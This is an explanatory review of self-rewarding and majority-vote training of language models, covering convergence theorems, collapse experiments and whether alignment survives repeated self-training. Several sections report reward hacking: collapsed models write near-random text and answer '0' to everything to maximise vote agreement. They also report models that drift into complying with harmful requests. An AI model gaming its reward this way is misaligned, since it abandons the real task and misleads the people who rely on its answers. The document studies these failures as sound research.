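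Training can also make a wrong answer more likely when the right answer starts with most of the probability. Suppose a model can express the right answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.6, and the wrong answer in only one way, with probability 0.4. The reward applies to whole texts, so with $\beta=1$ the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.57, 0.84 and 0.99 over three rounds. A majority vote over final answers would tend to pick the right one at the start. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues generally found larger gains when they chose answers by majority vote than by the probability of the whole text. A separate theorem describes where repeated training with majority voting leads, and such training can also make the model settle on a wrong answer.

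### The theorem for repeated rounds

The power law describes perfect updates, but real training sees only a finite sample of answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* asks how confident the model becomes under that limitation. It measures this with what it calls the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the current model's own most probable answer. At round 0 this is the same quantity as the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, and 2 if its top answer has probability 0.5 on every prompt. A few uncertain prompts can dominate it. If the top answer has probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.001 on one, $\kappa_t$ is about 12.

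#### A lower bound for one round

The paper first gives a limit on what one round can achieve with $n$ samples. For some hard problem, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most one half is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

If $\kappa_0=100$, $\log|\Pi|=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, this is 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples.

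The paper's definition of failure needs a correction. The paper defines failure using the new model's own top answer, and claims that the bound holds for any algorithm. But an algorithm could ignore its samples and return a model that always answers "yes". That model would have complete confidence in its top answer, so its failure rate would be zero. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their lower bound by requiring the new model to favour the starting model's top answer instead. Rearranging their result gives the same square-root formula, and the limit makes sense in that form.

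#### The bound after many rounds

The main theorem gives an upper bound on failure after $T$ rounds. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model then gives its own top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability,

$$F_T\lesssim\frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0},\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The factor $q$ is below 1, so the second part of $B_T$ shrinks with every round.

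The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and factors involving the logarithms of $n$ and $|\Pi|$. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The set $\Pi$ contains the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. For repeated rounds, this has to hold each time.
- Every round draws $n$ new prompts from the same distribution, and training minimises the loss on the resulting pairs exactly.
- The KL weight $\beta$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.
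- The top answer has a probability of at least $c>0$ on every prompt and in every round, including round 0.
- The top answer beats the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma>0$, again on every prompt and in every round.

The proof also requires that the trained model not put too much probability on answers the previous model rarely gave, but the theorem does not list this condition. Huang and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for the exact optimum and explicitly assume it for the other models in $\Pi$. The newer paper cites their lemma as if it covered the trained model too.

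Several of these assumptions are hard to meet for a chatbot. Two long answers may differ by a single comma and have almost the same probability, which makes $\gamma$ tiny and the bound very large. Such near-ties are enough to weaken the result, even if exact ties are negligible in practice, as the paper argues. The requirement on $\beta$ is also strict. With 10,000 samples per round and a hidden constant of 1, $\beta$ can be at most 0.01, and an exact first round would already make "Istanbul" all but certain.

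The hidden factors also matter. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. The bound in the appendix includes a factor of roughly this size, so $n$ would have to be around $10^{22}$ before the bound could fall below 1. Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand pairs per round. Counting every possible setting probably exaggerates how flexible fine-tuning is, and the paper gives tighter bounds for linear softmax models. It describes extending its guarantees to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an open problem.

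#### What counts as success

Under the theorem, a round is successful when the model puts a high probability on its own top answer. With $\delta=0.05$, success requires a probability above 0.95. A model that answers "Istanbul" with probability 0.96 succeeds on this prompt, while one that answers "Ankara" with probability 0.60 fails.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* accurately describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". But its title and conclusions present the theorem as a guarantee about alignment, and it calls the process a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The power law gives a counterexample, in which a 55% lean towards the wrong answer becomes 96%.

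The paper also treats a bounded $\kappa_t$ as protection against collapse, including collapse into a narrow, overconfident model. But $\kappa_t$ reaches its lowest value, 1, when the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so keeping $\kappa_t$ low cannot protect diversity.

The theorem's choice of reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, limits it further. The paper defends this choice by citing work in which confidence rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That is a reason to study confidence rewards, but a judge's score behaves differently because it can be higher for an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a fixed judge scores "Ankara" one point higher than "Istanbul". With $\beta=1$ and the same squared loss, one exact update would multiply the odds of "Ankara" by $e$, about 2.7, and raise its probability from 0.45 to 0.69. If the judge scored "Istanbul"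 higher, the update would lower the probability of "Ankara" instead. In the original recipe the judge also changes as the model trains, and none of the theorems here account for that change.

### Does the starting model stop mattering?

The bound in the 4 February 2026 preprint of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does not support the paper's conclusion that the influence of a poor starting model vanishes exponentially over successive rounds. If true, that conclusion would explain why self-rewarding training can recover from a weak start. A later version could change the definitions involved.

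The problem lies in the minimum confidence $c$. Because it covers all prompts and all rounds, including round 0, the starting model gives its top answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. So $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)$ is never more than $1/c$, and neither is its average:

$$\kappa_0\le\frac1c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\sqrt{\kappa_0}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt c}.$$

The term $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, which shrinks with more rounds, is therefore never larger than the fixed term $1/\sqrt c$, so even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound.

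Suppose the starting model's top answer has a probability of 0.01 on its least certain prompt, and $\kappa_0=25$. If confidence never falls lower, $c=0.01$ and the floor of $B_T$ is 10. With $n=10{,}000$, $B_T$ is 15 after one round, 11.5 after two and 10.5 after three. The starting model determines the floor here, and the floor makes up most of the bound even after one round.

The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed leads to the same conclusion. It requires $T$ to be at least of order

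$$\frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}.$$

Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, the numerator is zero or negative. The formula therefore implies that no rounds are needed to remove the starting model's influence, because the term representing that influence was never the larger of the two.

The recursion in the proof adds little for the same reason. It bounds $\kappa_t$ from above in each round and shows that these bounds approach a fixed value larger than $1+1/c$. But the definition of $c$ already guarantees that $\kappa_t\le1/c$ in every round. Substituting $1/c$ into the bound for the last round gives the floor term without any argument about the earlier rounds.

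Under exact updates, the floor depends only on the starting model. The probability of the top answer never falls from one round to the next, so $c$ is the starting model's lowest confidence. The margin grows by a factor of $1+1/\beta$ each round, so $\gamma$ is the starting model's smallest margin. A starting model with lower confidence or a smaller margin makes the bound worse, however many rounds follow.

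The theorem could instead define $c$ from round 1 onwards. Then $\kappa_0$ could be much larger than $1/c$, and the shrinking term would be meaningful. But the theorem would still assume that every later model is reasonably confident on every prompt, and a weak start puts that assumption in doubt. A convincing proof of recovery would have to derive that confidence from the training itself.

Even a repaired proof would show only that the model becomes confident, however uncertain it was at first. The answer it settles on would still depend on the starting model. With exact updates, a model that initially leans towards "Istanbul" and one that leans towards "Ankara" each become certain of the answer they started with.

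The paper also cites experiments, including the founding run, as showing large early gains followed by a plateau. The founding run does not show this pattern, because its win rate rose almost as much in the second DPO round as in the first, and there was no third round. The run also used a judge's scores, so even a clear plateau would have been weak evidence for a theorem about log-probabilities.

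### Convergence when the labels come from outside

Wu and colleagues study SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), in which the current model keeps writing new pairs of answers as it trains. The version they analyse marks the better answer in each pair "according to preference annotations", which come from outside the training loop, so it is not self-rewarding despite its name.

The objective $J(\theta)$ is the average of $\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, as in DPO, over pairs written by the current model. Changing the parameters $\theta$ therefore changes both the score on a pair and the kinds of pair that appear. This makes the objective harder to optimise than ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

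Optimisation is easiest when the objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction by at least some amount $\mu>0$. It then has a single peak, and its slope is small only near that peak. Wu and colleagues can guarantee strong concavity for SAIL only where $\beta$ times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174, which means a distance below about 1.74 when $\beta=0.1$.

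To extend the guarantee, they add a penalty:

$$J_\gamma(\theta)=J(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, not the margin from the earlier theorem. Wu and colleagues call the penalty reverse-KL, and it swaps the two models in the usual RLHF penalty. It is largest when the trained model gives too little probability to answers that the reference model often gives. Under their assumptions, the penalty adds curvature in every direction, and a large enough $\gamma$ makes the objective strongly concave over a ball around the initial parameters. If a step would take the model outside the ball, the algorithm moves it back to the edge.

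Their main result is linear convergence, meaning that the expected distance from the best value of $J_\gamma$ shrinks by a constant factor at each step, down to a level set by the noise in the gradients. Larger batches of pairs lower that level. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best value, training needs on the order of $\frac1\epsilon\log\frac1\epsilon$ samples, up to smaller factors. The guarantee applies to the gradient steps themselves and doesn't assume a perfect optimiser. Because the best parameters are unique, it also implies that the models settle near them if the noise is small.

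The guarantee is global only within the ball, and it applies to log-linear models, which for a language model roughly means training the final layer and freezing the rest. It also requires that changing the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the model's answer probabilities.

The conditions on curvature are tighter still. Let $L$ be the smoothness constant, which limits how sharply the objective can curve. Wu and colleagues can derive a value for $L$ from their other assumptions, but they find it too large for a useful rate, so they assume a smaller one. Their theorem multiplies the remaining gap at each step by

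$$\frac L\mu\left(1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The best choice, $\eta=\mu/L^2$, reduces this factor to $L/\mu-\mu/L$. It is below 1 only if $L/\mu$ is less than about 1.62, so the objective has to curve almost equally in all directions. At a ratio of 1.5, the gap shrinks by a sixth per step. At a ratio of 2, the bound grows by half per step and guarantees nothing. Standard results for smooth, strongly concave objectives give linear convergence at any ratio, so this restriction probably comes from the proof and not from the method.

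The experiments suggest that the penalty helps in practice. In the test closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the final layer and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. Llama 3 8B won 5% of comparisons when trained with ordinary SAIL and 13% when trained with the best penalty weight. For Phi-3, a smaller model, the figures were 16% and 23%. Both models still lost far more often than they won, so the results are evidence that the penalty improves training under tight constraints, but not that it leads to strong final performance.

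The argument would no longer hold if the model's own judgments replaced the annotators, because the labels would then depend on the parameters and the optimum could move as the model moved towards it. Other convergence results also rely on an outside signal. For example, *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* gives finite-sample guarantees for a model that trains on its own outputs only after they have been verified with a reward.

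### Would people prefer the limit?

A proof that people would prefer the limit of training must assume some connection between the reward and what people want. For sharpening, that connection can be the share $p$ of prompts on which the starting model's most likely answer is acceptable to people. If training produces an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened model, the new model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least $(p-\epsilon)(1-\delta)$ and at most $p+\epsilon+\delta$.

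For example, if $p=0.6$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05, the new model gives an acceptable answer between 52% and 70% of the time. With perfect sharpening, it does so exactly 60% of the time. Better optimisation makes the outcome more predictable, but $p$ depends on the starting model. Someone has to measure it with human judgments or another outside standard.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes a "latent value hypothesis" for feedback that a model writes about its own answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the approach behind Constitutional AI.) The hypothesis is that pretraining on internet text encodes human values as directions in the model's internal representations, that a written principle then selects the relevant directions, and that the model's judgments express them. This would explain how a model can judge by values that its ordinary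 answers don't reflect, a possibility that the log-probability reward leaves out.

Young formalises the idea in a linear model and derives conditions under which training on the model's own preferences improves alignment. The result addresses what people prefer more directly than the other theorems do, but it assumes a link between pretraining and human values that a sceptic would want tested. Even if the link holds, the result does not cover preferences that the pretraining text does not reveal.

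## What happens when training on self-assigned rewards continues for many steps?

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two DPO rounds, so their run provides little evidence about long training. Researchers have trained for much longer with majority voting, usually on mathematics problems with known answers, so that they could track the model's real accuracy. In most of these runs, accuracy rises for a while, then falls while the reward keeps rising.

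He et al. prove a theorem and report the widest set of experiments. The theorem explains why training concentrates a model's probability on its initial majority answer to a problem. It doesn't explain why accuracy can rise above that of the initial majority votes, or why some models end up giving the same answer to every problem. Both effects depend on how training on one problem changes the answers to others.

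### One problem: the majority answer takes over

Majority voting, as in TTRL, gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. Suppose training then fully solves the KL-penalised objective, with the current model as the reference. As in the DPO derivation, the solution multiplies each text's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Texts with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer has total probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, then

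$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7. The table tracks a problem where the most common answer is wrong.

| Full updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

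A log-probability reward concentrates probability on individual texts. Voting instead groups all texts that reach the same answer, and its update leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In the limit, the model always reaches the same answer to a given question but can still word its solution in many ways.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that majority-vote training drives the probability of the most probable response to 1, whether or not that response is correct. A later theorem by He and colleagues gives a rate. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the gap $1-p$ shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update (about 0.37 when $\beta=1$). The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every update.

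Those assumptions are too weak when each update goes only part of the way. For example, the probability could rise from 0.40 by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025, with the increase halving each time, and never pass 0.60.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}>0$ of the distance to the full solution. This is enough for geometric convergence to 1, but at a slower rate. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$, the factor multiplying the gap at each update approaches $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only for full updates. The appendix uses this limiting factor to bound the gap, although the gap shrinks more slowly while $p$ is small. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the gap in the example shrinks by 4% in the first update and by about 6% per update near the end. Reaching 0.99 takes nearly 70 of these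 updates, compared with five full ones.

The rate can't be compared directly with the main experiments, because their default setting had no KL penalty and therefore no $\beta$.

The assumption that the majority answer stays the same also depends on taking many votes. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less probable one wins a vote of eight samples about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. He et al. tested stability with 1,024 votes, training on each of four problems separately. The majority answer stayed the same, and its probability rose from 7–15% to over 98% in 50 updates.

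They also trained separately on 25 problems with a confidence reward, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it.

### Many problems: how wrong labels can still help

Training a model on its own majority votes can raise its accuracy above the share of problems whose majority answer was correct before training. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy would approach that share. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, majority votes among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 50.8% of the time. After He and colleagues trained the model by majority voting on those problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time.

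A more extreme experiment used 32 training problems chosen because the starting model's majority answer to each was wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, but accuracy on two separate mathematics tests had improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update sums the gradients from a batch of problems and changes parameters that all the problems share. With batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, so a wrong label had little effect on its own problem. The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of the batch size, while a signal that the problems share grows in proportion to the batch size.

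If each reward $r$ is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r$. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the problem, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update therefore keeps its direction and 40% of its size. In the experiments, random flips of up to 30% did not change the update's direction. The update lost that direction when the same share of rewards was flipped by a rule that selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

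Errors from majority voting behaved much like random ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two updates based on correct labels for different sets of problems had a cosine similarity of 0.606, while an update based on votes and one based on correct labels had a similarity of 0.600. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch, but a first-order estimate suggests that the vote-based update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

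These figures overstate the match because the comparison leaves out 92 of the 256 problems, those where the model's answers were all right or all wrong. When all the answers are wrong, correct labels produce no update, but voting can still reinforce the most common mistake. The match also did not extend to the final results, as Wilson and colleagues found that training on correct labels ended with better majority answers on unseen problems. They measured how the errors line up only in the starting model and at steps 10 and 20, far earlier than the collapses in most long runs.

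### The later collapse

He et al. ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight answers per problem. On three competition tests, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the vote-based reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

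The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of votes, the batch size for each parameter update and the KL penalty. Almost every setting eventually led to a decline, though some delayed it much longer than others. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

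They also compared five intrinsic rewards, each with its own tuned settings.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
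| Average log-probability per token | Choosing likely tokens | Repetition |
| Low average token entropy | Little uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. A product of token probabilities falls with every extra token, so it favours short answers. Averaging removes that penalty, and the model can then raise its score by adding predictable, repeated text.

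He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for intrinsic rewards, but their results for self-certainty don't clearly support this. Self-certainty stayed stable with every number of votes they tried, and it was the exception to their finding that a KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse. It also brought little improvement in those tests. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that the rewards that produced large gains also tended to fail when training continued.

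In an earlier study, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall with a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority voting and averaged its accuracy over three unseen competition tests. On two training sets, its peak accuracy roughly matched the peak from training on correct answers. On another, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance from training on correct answers, and then fell sharply. The reward and the distance from the starting model jumped at the same time.

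The two studies seem to disagree about how soon collapse comes because their steps were different sizes. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems by its peak. They used 32 votes per problem. With the same number of votes, He and colleagues' model collapsed within 180 steps of 64 problems each, or about 11,500 problems. Their most stable run lasted about 64,000 problems.

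After the collapse, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues wrote almost random text followed by a final answer that barely depended on the question. This strategy is optimal for the reward, because if a model answers "0" every time, all its votes agree and every answer earns full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports two examples from step 846 of training Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both answers received full reward. The model could still do at least some of the reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

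### Why more problems can make training less stable

He et al. varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 and trained for 600 steps in every run. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeats. Each step used 32 problems, so the model saw every problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest set only once or twice. Since every run was equally long, less training can't explain why the small sets were more stable.

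The theorem for a single problem doesn't explain this difference. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that it depends on whether the model learns separate answers faster than it drifts towards a common one.

#### The model of coupled problems

In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

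The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ might represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If $p$ is the probability of plus, a vote among three samples pushes the log-odds by an average of

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is zero at $p=0.5$, grows until $p$ is about 0.79, then weakens as the model becomes certain. Over many small steps of size $\eta$, the log-odds follow

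$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model more confident in its current answer to that problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem appears in fewer updates. The second term moves all the problems together, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose half the problems lean towards plus with $p=0.62$, and the other half lean equally towards minus. Their pushes are each 0.058 in size and cancel. If chance then raises all the log-odds by 0.1, the push from the plus problems grows to 0.067 and that from the minus problems weakens to 0.047. The average push is now towards plus, so the shared parameter moves further that way and the imbalance grows.

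This feedback lasts only while enough problems are undecided. Once the model gives each preferred answer a probability above 0.79, a small shared push dies away. A larger training set keeps problems undecided for longer, which gives the shared drift more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c\approx\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln[F_{\max}/F(a)]},$$

where $a$ is the size of the initial log-odds, $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push and $\Lambda_c$ is the amount of amplification needed for collapse. Simulations put $\Lambda_c$ at about 2.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the starting probabilities above, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Above the threshold, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Doubling $\lambda$ lowered the simulated threshold to about 100.

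The figure of 536 is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this doesn't confirm the theory, because Ding chose $\lambda=0.1$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

#### Tests on a small network

Ding also trained small Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The experiment had 924 majority-vote training runs. One version of the network was built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its answer. This removed almost all the shared push towards one answer, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared push about as strong as a problem's effect on itself, or stronger, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared push can cause collapse, at least in this small network.

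Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were right about the majority outcome in 71% of test conditions, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. The predictions ranked the runs fairly well by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. One network that was expected to have almost no amplification collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes some of the errors to changes during training in how strongly problems affect one another.

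Ding also tried adding a bonus for using plus and minus equally often across the batch. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task. Varied answers are therefore not enough to show that training is going well.

Ding's model also includes a coupling that protects against collapse. Learning one answer can make the trained model more confident in its existing answers to other problems, so those problems leave the undecided range sooner. When this coupling is strong enough, adding more problems no longer causes collapse. However, Ding's model doesn't include a shared direction that makes answers more accurate, which Wilson and colleagues found early in training. A fuller account would need both effects. Ding also didn't test any pretrained language models.

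### Using collapse to compare starting models

Some models collapse much sooner than others. In He and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version of it trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, remained stable throughout the run. Larger models were not always more stable, as Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

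The researchers propose using this timing to choose which models to train with correct answers. Their indicator, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose vote-based reward equals the true reward. It gets that low only when nearly every answer agrees with a wrong majority.

Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. The timing of collapse predicted those gains better than a common alternative, which compares the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts with the accuracy of a single attempt. A fast version of the test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, while training them on correct answers used 6.66 billion.

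The sample was only seven models, which fell into two groups in the fast test. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and four between steps 112 and 195. The correlation may partly reflect a general difference between the groups, so it is weaker evidence that the indicator can rank similar models.

He and colleagues also state that the indicator needs no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but finding the collapse step does, because reward accuracy is defined by comparison with the true reward. A developer without labels could instead look for a sudden rise in agreement, though agreement also rises when a model settles on correct answers.

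### Why some long runs stay stable

Several runs avoided collapse, for different reasons. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding baselines collapsed, while training was steadier with a reward that also uses votes on rephrased versions of each question. The table compares this method with the stable runs in the other studies.

| Run | Main source of stability | Outside information used |
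|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, early stopping | Ending training near its peak | Correct answers for 1% of DAPO |
| Shafayat and colleagues, fixed labels | Votes taken once from the starting model | No correct answers |
| Shafayat and colleagues, easiest third of DAPO | Choice of problems | Correct answers in one version, none in the other |
| He and colleagues, 32 or 128 problems | Small training set | No correct answers |
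| He and colleagues, model trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Starting model | Solutions from a stronger model |
| *Co-rewarding* | Reward based partly on rephrased questions | Rephrased questions |

Early stopping preserves a good model but doesn't make the reward safe for further training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to choose when to stop.

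Fixed labels come from the starting model, which gives different answers to different problems, so a model that always answers "0" would no longer earn full reward. Training with these labels was more stable than training with updated votes and performed about as well. However, when He et al. fixed both the labels and the sampled answers and then made 1,024 updates, the vote-based reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the competition tests dropped to zero. The old samples may have caused this failure, since Shafayat et al. kept sampling new answers, but fixed labels alone don't guarantee that accuracy will hold.

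Training on the easiest third of DAPO remained stable for three passes and performed about as well as training on the full set with correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues got similar stability whether they chose the problems by the model's true accuracy or by how strongly its votes agreed. Three passes through a third of the data are only about as long as one pass through all of it, or roughly 1,100 steps at 16 problems per step. That is about twice as long as training on the full set took to reach its peak.

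*Co-rewarding* is stable because of its reward, but the same shortcut remains available in principle. Rephrasing may make the shortcut harder to learn, but a model that answers "0" to both the original and the rephrased question still gets perfect agreement, so it earns just as much reward.

### What applies to a model that judges its own answers

He et al. studied only tasks with checkable answers. Their theorem doesn't cover a judge's score, and their experiments don't show when judge-based training would collapse. A judge that reads the question would probably give "0" a low score as an answer to a request for advice, so this shortcut may not work.

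Other shared habits could still spread, such as writing longer answers, which can raise scores on many unrelated prompts. Ding's theory suggests how such a habit might grow, but it assumes majority voting.

The direct evidence on longer judge-based training is mixed. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the win rate over four rounds in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments but lowered Llama 3's accuracy over five rounds in the CREAM experiments.

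## Does alignment survive repeated self-training?

None of the theorems described so far guarantees that alignment survives repeated self-training, and experiments on related methods have had mixed results. In one experiment, models that had refused most harmful requests complied with nearly all of them after repeated training on their own output. In another, training a model on its own answers made it safer. The outcome seems to depend on what each round trains the model to do and on whether the source of the training signal changes along with the model.

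### What a guarantee could preserve

A guarantee has to name what training must leave intact. Each of the following is a different promise:

- The model rarely behaves harmfully. A developer might choose a set of harmful test requests and require the model to comply with no more than 5% of them.
- The judge agrees with people. When the model compares two answers, it must go on ranking them as people would.
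- The model pursues the same goal as before.

Rates of behaviour are the easiest to state precisely. Let $D$ be the set of test requests, $H_x$ the harmful answers to request $x$, and $\tau$ the limit. Preservation then means that

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\pi_t(H_x\mid x)\right]\le\tau\qquad\text{for every round } t.$$

A model can satisfy one of these guarantees without satisfying another. If 5% of answer pairs differ in safety, a judge could rank all of those pairs wrongly and still agree with people on 95% of pairs overall. DPO would then train the model to prefer the harmful answers. Two models might also refuse the same requests, one to avoid harm and the other because refusing scored well in training. Their behaviour would differ only where refusing no longer scored well.

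Goals are also much harder to measure than behaviour, which is why most of the theory about preserving them concerns idealised agents. Researchers can measure how often a judge agrees with people, but they need new human rankings because each round of training produces new kinds of answers. In the original experiment, the judge agreed with people slightly more often after two rounds, but the test used everyday requests, so the result is weak evidence about safety.

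The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a judge can let unsafe changes through. Its standards may shift as it learns from outputs it selected earlier, or they may stay fixed but be biased from the start. A test of whether the judge has changed would detect only the shift. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats whether constraints are preserved as a separate question from whether a system has really improved. It finds that studies of systems that revise their own improvement process have examined capability gains more closely than whether constraints survive.

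### Why convergence is not enough

A training process that converges can start below a limit on harmful behaviour and end above it. Suppose a model either refuses a harmful request or gives a harmful answer. It gives the harmful answer with probability 0.55 on 30% of these requests and with probability 0.05 on the rest. Overall, it answers harmfully 20% of the time, which is within a limit of 25%.

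If the model is then trained with exact updates on the log-probability reward analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, it learns to always give whichever reply was already more likely for each request. It ends up refusing 70% of the requests every time and answering the other 30% harmfully every time. Its harmful rate rises to 30%, even though it meets the theorem's criterion for success by becoming more confident on every request.

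Convergence also doesn't ensure that the other two promises hold. Successive judges can share the same errors about safety, and a model's answers can stop changing while still fitting several different goals equally well.

### How small changes add up

The KL penalty might offer another way to get a guarantee. If each round changes the model's answer probabilities only slightly, its behaviour should also change only slightly.

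Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, makes this precise. For any two models $P$ and $Q$ and any set $A$ of answers,

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

If one round of self-training changes the model by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, the probability of any behaviour changes by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$. Because the bound applies to every behaviour, nobody has to decide beforehand which ones to worry about.

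Changes from separate rounds can all be in the same direction, so the bound on the total change after $T$ rounds is $T\times0.1$. After ten rounds the bound is 1.0, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than that.

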